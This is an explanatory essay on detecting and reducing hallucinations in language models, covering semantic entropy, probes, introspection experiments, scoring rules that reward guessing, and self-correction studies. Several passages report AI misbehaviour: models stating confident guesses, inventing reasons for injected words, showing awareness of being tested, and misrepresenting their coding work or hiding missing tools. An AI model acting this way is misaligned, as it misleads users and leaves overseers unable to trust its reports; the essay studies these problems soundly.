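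Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They withheld the background passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. Their main measure is the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

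Semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Three rival methods scored between 0.687 and 0.698: the entropy of the exact wording, the model's own verdict on its answer, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The result for semantic entropy hardly changed with the family or size of the model. It still puts about one pair in five the wrong way round, so it is far from reliable. But the detector was given no right answers, and the model that sorted the answers only had to compare their meanings. The information about which answers were doubtful therefore came from the model under test, although Farquhar and colleagues say that such a model does not know it has this information. This is good evidence against the strong version of the argument.

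A second biography of the same person may leave out half the claims in the first and add others, so Farquhar and colleagues had a program split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into claims and write questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Among 150 claims, semantic entropy identified the false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. With this method, a question about Varnholt's date of birth would get several different dates. The method might also catch the story about the night on the riverbed, since the model would be unlikely to invent it twice.

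Answers can differ for harmless reasons. When asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered 1998 in some cases and 1 October 1998 in others. The method sorted these answers into separate groups and wrongly reported a confabulation. A request to name a tributary of the Danube would cause a similar problem, because ten different answers could all be correct. Farquhar and colleagues don't try to distinguish this variation from variation caused by a lack of knowledge.

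### Stronger and cheaper versions

Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, try to make the grouping less brittle. In the original method, the groups can depend on the order in which the program takes the answers, and each answer has to go into exactly one group. Li and Du let an answer belong partly to several groups, which should help with cases like the year and the full date. They also replace ordinary entropy with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable setting $\alpha$:

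$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_c p_c^{\alpha}.$$

A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to the largest groups. For the groups of six, three and one, the formula gives about 1.10 at $\alpha=0$, where it depends only on the number of groups, and 0.78 at $\alpha=2$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the result approaches the ordinary entropy of 0.90. Li and Du apply the formula to a table of similarities between answers rather than to simple shares like these. They report steadier estimates that better separate right answers from wrong ones, especially when there are few answers to compare. But ten answers that give the same false date would still score at or near zero.

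Li and colleagues combine several measures of disagreement into a detector with a limit on false alarms. They collect questions that the model nearly always answers correctly to learn what scores are normal. If there are 99 such questions and only one of them scores as high as a new question, the new score gets a p-value of $(1+1)/(1+99)=0.02$. The detector raises an alarm if any measure is unusual enough, after allowing for the number of measures. It performed consistently across four families of models, while the individual measures did well with some and poorly with others. The detector does use some outside information, because somebody has to supply reference answers to identify the questions that the model gets right.

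Generating and comparing ten answers takes more than ten times as much computation as generating one. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation, called semantic entropy probes, which estimate the entropy from a model's internal activity without generating the extra answers. Their developers intended them to detect errors about as well as the full method. But when *PARALLAX* (2026) retested the probes alongside other detectors, the probes performed close to chance on every set of questions.

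### Early attempts to read what a model knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. They showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "true", which they called P(True). P(True) was higher for right answers than for wrong ones often enough to be useful, and it worked better if the model first saw several of its other answers to the same question. But the models tended to rate their own answers as more plausible, as premise 3 of the argument predicts.

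The researchers also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". A model trained to do this on trivia could also predict, to some extent, which mathematics and programming questions it would get right, but its probabilities were badly calibrated there. P(IK) rose when the researchers added a relevant document to the question.

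A model might predict which questions it will answer correctly by learning which questions are hard in general. Kadavath and colleagues partly checked for this by comparing two equally capable models with different training data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so at least some of what it had learned was about itself, but perhaps not much, because the difference was small.

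In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a separate small neural network to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's internal activity. This kind of classifier is called a probe. Manakul and colleagues point out that the method requires labelled sentences and full access to the model, which users of commercial products often don't have.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the simplest kind, the linear probe, using an imaginary network of three neurons. Suppose their average activity is (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) for true statements and (0.2, 0.2, 0.7) for false ones. The difference between these, (0.6, 0, −0.2), is the probe. To classify a new statement, the probe multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number and adds up the results. The midpoint between the two averages gives a total of 0.18,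 so a statement with a higher total counts as true. A statement with activity (0.7, 0.9, 0.5) has a total of 0.42 − 0.10 = 0.32, so it counts as true.

This arithmetic may separate true statements from false ones by something other than their truth. If most of the true statements in the training set were about famous people and most of the false ones were about unknown people, the probe might detect fame instead. Such accidental matches have many more ways to arise in real models, which have far more of these numbers. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, has 4,096 at each layer.

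Azaria and Mitchell's probe has still held up better than many later methods. In *PARALLAX*, it averaged an AUROC of 0.878 across twelve models on the HaluBench benchmark, while five other methods that read internal activity stayed near chance. Token probabilities scored only 0.54 on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and 0.51 on a set of answers written from supplied documents, because the models assigned about as much probability to their false answers as to their true ones. A newer probe called DRIFT reached 0.729 on TruthfulQA, so internal activity can carry information about errors that the output probabilities lack.

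### How a familiar name can lead to an invention

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced part of the process that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers a question or declines. They broke down the model's activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept, and followed how some features strengthen or suppress others.

Researchers tested a language model with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When they gave it an unfinished sentence about which sport he plays, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". When they asked the question in a chat, it replied with an apology and said it could find no record of him. This refusal came from a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default in a chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them.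 The name Michael Jordan activates the suppressing features, so the model answers "basketball".

The researchers then turned up the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they turned those features down during the question about Jordan, its answers sometimes expressed uncertainty. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answers.

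The same mechanism can fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features for familiar names and known answers, which reduced the model's tendency to decline. Once the model had begun to answer, a famous paper in the right field was a reasonable guess. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy as well.

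Karpathy's name produced a signal of familiarity, but the model lacked the knowledge that usually goes with it. This is roughly the reverse of the fault in Capgras patients, who recognise a face but get no feeling of familiarity from it. If having an obituary in the prompt made Varnholt's name count as familiar, that familiarity could likewise lead a model to supply a birthday that the obituary doesn't contain.

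This explanation is incomplete. Turning up the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and the researchers often had to make large changes to feature activity to see an effect. They also studied only a few prompts closely. The mechanism may only predict, from the name, what information the model is likely to have.

### Familiar but false

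In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. They asked two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 12,293 factual questions each. They then divided the wrong answers into two kinds by blocking the flow of information from the name in the question to the place where the model produces its answer, and measuring how much the model's probabilities changed.

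They called an error an "associated" hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. An example is the statement that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, since his name and the city often appear together in training data. They called the error "unassociated" if the change was smaller, as when a model makes up a birthplace for someone it has learned nothing about.

They then measured how well various signals could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROC figures for Llama were:

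| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the last token before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activity at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The method in the last row doesn't use the model at all. It uses the number of people who look up a subject on Wikipedia, which is almost as good for spotting pure inventions as the model's activity. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be how well known the subject is.

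The errors were sorted by blocking attention, so it is unsurprising that attention does not separate associated errors from correct answers. But the sorting did not use the activity at the name or at the last token, and probes that read this activity also did much worse on associated errors.

Cheang and colleagues wrongly give "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as an example of a correct answer. Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago. Evidently, a strong association can cause human readers to miss a false statement too.

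Associated errors made up 16 percent of Llama's mistakes and were much more common for famous subjects. For the subjects with the fewest page views, about 1 percent of all answers were associated errors and 94 percent were unassociated errors. For the subjects with the most page views, the figures were 14 and 34 percent, so nearly three in ten mistakes were of the kind that is hard to detect with probes. A larger model that has learned more facts may make fewer unassociated errors, leaving a higher share of associated ones. Probes could then catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes even as the model improved.

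*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) also predicts that detectors will work unevenly, but it divides errors by whether any rewording of the question or change of settings gets the model to answer correctly. This division is close to the one between missing and unused information. It is sensible for studying errors, but it can't serve as a detector, because the person rewording the question has to know the right answer to recognise it.

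### Moving to a new subject

A useful detector has to work on questions unlike those in its training set, and probes often don't. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that probes performed almost at random outside their training data, even when the new task was also question answering with a similar structure. The most elaborate methods had no clear advantage over simple linear probes. PARALLAX's good average across twelve models doesn't contradict this, because a probe that works on many models may still fail on an unfamiliar subject.

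*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) compared a probe, which reads the model's internal activity, with a score that uses only the model's confidence in its answer. The score worked better on new subjects, although the internal activity contains far more information. The extra information may be part of the problem, because a probe can use it to learn which sorts of question the model usually gets wrong, and this shortcut doesn't work when the questions change.

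The signal can also vary by subject. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested measures of the shape of a model's internal activity. For the most serious factual errors, the best measure for each subject reached an AUROC of 0.92 in mathematics, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting. The measure that worked best in mathematics was not the best in the other two. All the measures also reacted somewhat to text that was merely under-confident (AUROC 0.59 to 0.69), so a detector based on them could flag a true sentence because it sounded hesitant.

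### Asking a model about its own activity

A model might be able to report such signs itself. This is hard to test because a model can make up a claim about its internal state as easily as it can make up a birthday. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic addressed this problem by putting a known pattern into the model's activity and checking whether the model reported it.

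In one trial, Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activity while it processed text in capital letters, and subtracted its activity for a comparison text. Lindsey then told the model that somebody might inject a "thought" into its activity, added the resulting pattern, and asked whether it noticed anything. The model immediately replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything from which it could have inferred this answer.

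Lindsey repeated this with 50 randomly chosen words. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the word about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. When Lindsey instead asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 trials showed signs of introspection. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

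In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually answered that it was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant the word and made up a reason, much as the split-brain patient did to explain the shovel. The model's judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activity, which means that a later judgement can draw on information that doesn't appear in the answer.

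*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment with large open models. The models often detected that something had happened but could not identify it, and their guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found moderate rates of detection and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was best in the assistant role that models learn in post-training, which suggests that further training might improve it.

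It is unclear how much this ability would help with hallucinations. An injected pattern is out of place in the model's activity, but if the model produces an invented birthday in the same way as a true one, there may be nothing unusual to detect.

### Turning activity into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to read a model's activity without relying on the model's answers about itself. The method uses three copies of the same model. The first is the one under study, the second turns a piece of the first copy's activity into a written explanation, and the third tries to reconstruct the activity from the explanation alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the explanation has to carry information about the activity.

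These explanations can reveal things that the model doesn't write. On a set of coding problems, they indicated that Claude was aware of being tested 26 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent in ordinary conversations. An explanation might also show that a model was guessing a date, but these results don't cover false facts.

The explanations can also contain hallucinations. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which didn't appear in the conversation. Anyone can check a claim like that against the conversation, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for general themes in the explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods. The process also takes a lot of computation, since it generates hundreds of tokens for every piece of activity it explains.

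The method requires so much computation that it is impractical for reading every token of a long conversation or for large-scale monitoring of a model during training. Anthropic has used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment, and is working to make it more reliable and reduce the computation it needs.

### Is a probe an independent check?

Training a probe requires information from outside the model, because people or a database must label the statements in its training set as true or false. Karbasi and colleagues showed that this kind of information could make detection possible. After training, however, the probe receives only the model's activity, so it can't supply a birthday that the model never learned and can at most indicate that 14 March looks like a guess.

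How independent the probe is depends on the kind of mistake. A model may state a made-up birthday as fluently as a real one, but a probe trained on similar questions can rate the made-up one as more doubtful over 90 percent of the time. The probe is then a fairly independent check, even though its only input is the model's activity. It is much less independent on associated errors, because the link between Obama and Chicago that leads to the wrong answer also makes the activity look like ordinary recall. An AUROC of 0.69 is better than guessing, but a cut-off strict enough to catch most of these errors would also reject many correct answers.

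The labels can also introduce errors. If the people labelling the statements share a misconception, the probe will learn to classify it as true, even in a model that has learned the truth. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no labels, but it can detect errors only when the answers vary. Using both methods would help if they missed different errors. But Cheang and colleagues found that methods comparing repeated answers also struggle with associated errors, so the combination would probably add little where probes are weakest.

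Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a system could search for evidence when entropy is high, so that it doesn't have to look up every claim. Such a system would probably look for Varnholt's birth record if the model's answers gave different birthdays. If the model gave 14 March every time, the low entropy would not trigger a search.

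## Can training teach a model to say that it does not know?

A model's internal activity often distinguishes a guess from a fact, yet the model still gives the guess as its answer. It may be unable to act on the difference, or it may have learned to guess because training rewarded guessing. One way to find out is to train the model to decline more questions. If it had only learned to guess, it would mostly decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, whereas a model that couldn't act on the difference would give up right and wrong answers alike.

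### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam. Most tests of models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose two models each know 60 of 100 answers. One says "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 4 of them right and scores 64, although it has made 36 false statements. As long as a guess has any chance of being right, guessing scores better on average than declining to answer.

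Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine score answers this way. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Test scores affect a model only if developers train with them in mind, but reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers directly creates the same incentive to guess. Human preferences may add to this incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so a plausible invention can get a higher rating than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats test scoring and training on human ratings as separate causes of hallucination. If that is right, better test scoring would fix only part of the problem,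 because it wouldn't change what raters prefer.

### Guessing without shame

Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. At school he guessed on multiple-choice questions. But when a test asked who had negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona, he didn't write "John Smith", even though it had a slightly better chance of being right than a blank. He thinks embarrassment stops people from making such guesses, and that language models make them because they have no shame. On this view, a hallucination is a very human kind of guess, not a sign that the machine is bizarre or mindless.

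Pretraining discourages overconfidence, because it penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the token that came next. As one of Astral Codex Ten's readers pointed out, Alexander is therefore wrong about pretraining when he writes that training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. Suppose a birthday is a single token and the model knows nothing about it. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its penalty is $\ln 365$, or about 5.9. If it puts 90 percent on 14 March and spreads the rest evenly, its average penalty is about 8.2. The confident statement appears when the software picks one of the 365 dates and writes it down without any sign of doubt.

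Alexander also says researchers have seen deception-related features activate while a model hallucinates, and concludes that the model knows it is guessing. Another reader replied that brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when people endorse both equally. An internal difference is therefore weak evidence that the model has knowledge it can use.

In the same discussion, Alexander said that an earlier draft had also compared hallucinations to Wernicke's, a neurological disorder that can involve confabulation. He now considers that comparison misleading, partly because he doesn't see how training would encourage errors of that kind.

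A student can sensibly leave a question blank only if they have some idea of whether their answer is right. The comparison with students therefore assumes that a model has a reliable sense of this too, and those who argue for an independent check question that assumption.

### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold, $t$, in their instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

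$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$.

With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues mistakenly print 2.) A model that is 60 percent sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. A model that is 80 percent sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. With $t=0.5$, a wrong answer loses only 1 point, so the model that is 60 percent sure should answer too.

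Some exams for people have long had such penalties, including several in India and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because the right amount of caution depends on the penalty, so no single model can do best unless the penalty is stated. They also want developers to apply the rule to tests they already compete on, such as the software-repair test SWE-bench, because they expect a few extra hallucination tests to have little effect while the main tests reward guessing.

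The rule works only as well as the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is right only 60 percent of the time when its confidence is 90 percent, it will answer when it should abstain and lose an average of 0.6 points on each such question.

### How often models guess

At Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Jackson, Keating and colleagues built a test that penalises guessing (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The original version had 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models get no documents or tools and are told to answer only if they are confident.

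One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. If $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $p$ the number of partly correct ones and $a$ the number of abstentions, then

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{i+p+a}.$$

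The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. A model that got 99 of 100 questions right and guessed wrongly on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100 percent. The test therefore also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to Kalai's rule with $t=0.5$.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as answering 57 percent of questions correctly, with a net score (right minus wrong) of 20. Out of every 100 questions, the model therefore got 57 right and 37 wrong, and declined or partly answered the other 6. It gave wrong answers to 86 percent of the 43 questions it didn't get right. Leaving out partly correct answers, about 39 percent of the answers it gave were wrong (37 of 94).

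The benchmark changed in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version as a result. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The table below converts published results into approximate counts per 100 questions. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

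| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 1 | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% |

The change of version makes comparisons between the first two rows and the last two imprecise, but it can't plausibly explain the difference between Google's two models. Gemini 4 Carbon gets slightly more questions right than Gemini 3 Pro and gives about 5 wrong answers instead of 41. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gets about nine more right than Gemini 4 Carbon but 17 more wrong. By these counts, Fable 5.1 would be the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one.

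OpenAI's models have improved too. In September, before the change of version, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher, so it didn't reduce its errors only by answering fewer questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

A low rate can also mean that a model hardly answers anything. In earlier results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the net score. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

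Artificial Analysis now includes both measures in its overall Intelligence Index, with accuracy counting for 10 percent and the hallucination rate for 5. This is close to the reform that Kalai and colleagues wanted, because it changes the incentives on a general leaderboard. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and declines the rest would raise its expected index score by guessing on one more only if the guess had more than a 56 percent chance of being right.

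### OpenAI's own figures

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement from September 2026, reports much lower scores on an "internal hallucination benchmark", 4.2 percent for Astra and 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores probably measure something different. The announcement also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" and says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate claims about its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two scores. If this is the same test, it would count a false claim to have opened a file but not a factual error such as a wrong birthday.

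Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed the figures to 2 and 9.4 percent on launch day and later changed them back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the setup. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the technical documentation gave barely any details of the test, not even the number of items.

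That documentation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), does describe a separate test of factual errors. OpenAI ran Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the one the user had reported. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use. If some of the reported errors came from Sol, the choice of conversations would also make Sol look worse relative to Astra.

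### Training a model to decline

The simplest way to teach a model to decline to answer is to train it on examples. Developers can ask it each question several times, check the answers against a key, and train it to reply "I don't know" to the questions it usually gets wrong. Similar training may explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport in a chat but wrote "pickleball" when completing a sentence.

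The training examples have to match what the particular model can already answer. Refusals to questions it can answer may teach it to withhold facts, while answers it has not already learned may teach it to make claims it has no basis for. Kalai and colleagues cite a finding by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues that training on new information can reduce hallucinations at first and then increase them.

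Developers can also reward calibrated confidence. In one such scheme, the model states a probability $q$ with its answer. It earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the square of the difference between $q$ and that result. A model that is 60 percent sure and says so can expect

$$0.6-(0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2)=0.36$$

points. If it claims to be certain, it can expect only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the honest figure pays better. An advantage over refusal is that the user still gets the answer, together with a warning. But stating a probability for every claim would make for awkward prose. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model saying that it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

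Developers can also train models to report their own errors. They can ask for a separate report after the answer and reward that report only for honesty, so that admitting a mistake doesn't lower the answer's score. The Astra system card includes two tests of whether models disclose problems with their work, although it doesn't link the results to this method. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

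These results are encouraging, but in these cases the model usually has evidence of the problem, such as a missing tool or a test it never ran. A model that has mistaken 14 March for Hedda Varnholt's birthday has no such evidence, so being more honest would not help it report the error.

The main drawback of making a model more cautious is that it withholds more right answers. Suppose a model assigns 60 percent confidence to each of 100 answers, and that confidence is accurate. If it must be at least 75 percent confident to answer, it will decline all 100, avoiding about 40 errors but losing about 60 right answers. The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose is worse than no answer, while someone looking for ideas may prefer the guesses.

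Published results rarely show how many correct answers a model withholds by saying it is unsure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a difficult factual test in 12 languages. The model answered 12.1 percent of the questions wrongly and said it was unsure about 55.2 percent. The digest calls this well calibrated, but that depends on how many of the "unsure" questions the model would have got right if forced to answer.

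### From single facts to a whole account

Gemini 4 Carbon's results favour the incentive explanation. Leaving out partly correct answers, about 92 percent of its answers were right (59 of 64). If it had declined questions at random, it could have answered about 92 percent of the whole test correctly, but the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis lists for any model is 68 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon must therefore have declined mostly questions that it would have got wrong, and it did so without tools or a second opinion.

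This is further evidence against the strong version of the argument, that no single model can notice its own errors. The middle version, that a model can't do so reliably, has not yet been refuted. About one in thirteen of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers was still wrong, although it was instructed to answer only if it was confident. Training a model to decline also usually requires an answer key, which is an outside check.

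Each question in AA-Omniscience asks for one fact, and the model can decline to answer. A biography may contain twenty facts. If each has a 92 percent chance of being right, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that they are all right is $0.92^{20}$, or about 19 percent. To reach 75 percent confidence in the whole biography, the model would need about 98.6 percent confidence in each fact. Refusing to write the biography would be unhelpful, so the model needs to find the doubtful details and leave them out.

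Some tests do grade whole documents. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 consists of legal assignments, and according to Artificial Analysis, work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra set a new record on the test, with more than double the pass rate of Claude Fable 5.2. However, the model works from supplied documents, so its score is weak evidence of how well it can judge a long account written from memory.

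Leaving out doubtful details would also let some errors through. It could remove Varnholt's birthday. But suppose the model is 80 percent sure that she was an only child and 80 percent sure that Emil was her younger brother. With a threshold of 75 percent, it would state both, and at least one must be false. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because a model can be right about 80 percent of everything it is 80 percent sure of even if two of those statements contradict each other. To find the contradiction, the model has to compare the two statements, not just estimate its confidence in each.

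## Can a model correct itself by reviewing its own answer?

A model that rereads its biography of Hedda Varnholt can compare the two claims about her siblings. In the usual procedure, software sends the same model three requests: answer the question, review the answer and describe any problems, then answer again using the review. The last two steps may repeat. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this "intrinsic self-correction" if the model gets no outside information.

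### The answer key in the loop

Several early papers reported large gains from this procedure. Huang and colleagues repeated two of the methods, RCI and Reflexion, and found that the gains depended on an oracle. The software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped as soon as the model got it right. The model could therefore never spoil a right answer. When the researchers took the key away and let the models decide for themselves whether to change an answer, accuracy fell. The figures below are percentages of right answers after up to two reviews:

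| Model and test | First answer | With answer key | Without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

An answer key is especially useful on the common-sense questions because they are multiple choice with five options. If the first choice is wrong, a program that picks at random among the other four will find the right one within two attempts half the time. This would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 percent to about 88 percent, nearly as high as the model reached with its reviews. With enough attempts, a model could also find Varnholt's birthday if an answer key ruled out each wrong date, of which there are up to 364.

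The drop to 41.8 percent may be partly due to the wording of the request, which told the model to find problems with its answer and so implied that there were some. When the researchers used a more neutral request, asking GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its mathematics score fell only from 91.5 to 91.0 percent. But Llama 2's score fell from 62 to 41.5 percent with the same neutral wording.

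Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in the tests of Self-Refine, another method of this kind. One task was to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words. The first request didn't clearly require all of them, but in the review the model had to list the missing ones. When Huang's team put the full instruction in the first request, GPT-3.5 used 82 percent of the words in its first answer and 75 percent after reviewing it.

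Reviewing an answer also takes extra computation, which could improve accuracy if used in other ways. In one test, copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to school mathematics problems and got 83.0 percent right using nine responses per problem. A majority vote among nine separate answers got 88.2 percent right.

### When does a review pay?

Reviewing its own answers can make a model less accurate, even if it is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its review fixes 30 percent of the wrong answers and spoils 10 percent of the right ones. The review fixes 6 answers but spoils 8, which leaves 78 correct.

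If $a$ is the accuracy before the review, $f$ the share of wrong answers it fixes and $s$ the share of right answers it spoils, the accuracy afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-s) + (1-a)f .$$

The review helps if the answers it fixes, $(1-a)f$, outnumber the answers it spoils, $as$. Rearranging gives the break-even condition

$$a < \frac{f}{f+s}.$$

With these rates, the break-even point is 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent accuracy. A model that started with 60 right answers would end with 66. The more accurate the model, the larger $f$ has to be relative to $s$ for review to help. At 80 percent accuracy, $f$ has to be more than four times $s$, and at 99 percent, more than 99 times.

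Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that if the two rates stay constant, repeated reviews move accuracy towards the same level wherever it starts. The model that started at 80 percent would go to 78, then 76.8, and continue down towards 75, while the one that started at 60 would climb towards 75. The researchers used rates measured from a single review to predict accuracy over five, and the predictions closely matched the results. With an oracle, $s$ is zero and the formula leads to 100 percent, which explains why the early experiments looked so promising.

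### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. They had Google's PaLM 2 write step-by-step solutions to problems such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap. When asked to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity", the model dropped "hypochlorite" in the fourth step. People who marked the first mistake in each solution almost always agreed with one another. GPT-4 did best of five language models, but it identified the first wrong step, or correctly said there was none, only 53 percent of the time.

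The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it redo the solution from there. Depending on the task, it fixed between 18 and 44 percent of the wrong answers and made at most 11 percent of the right ones wrong. When it restarted from a random step instead, it fixed between 5 and 22 percent of the wrong answers. For the task about swapped objects, the break-even point calculated from the rates with the true location is about 87 percent.

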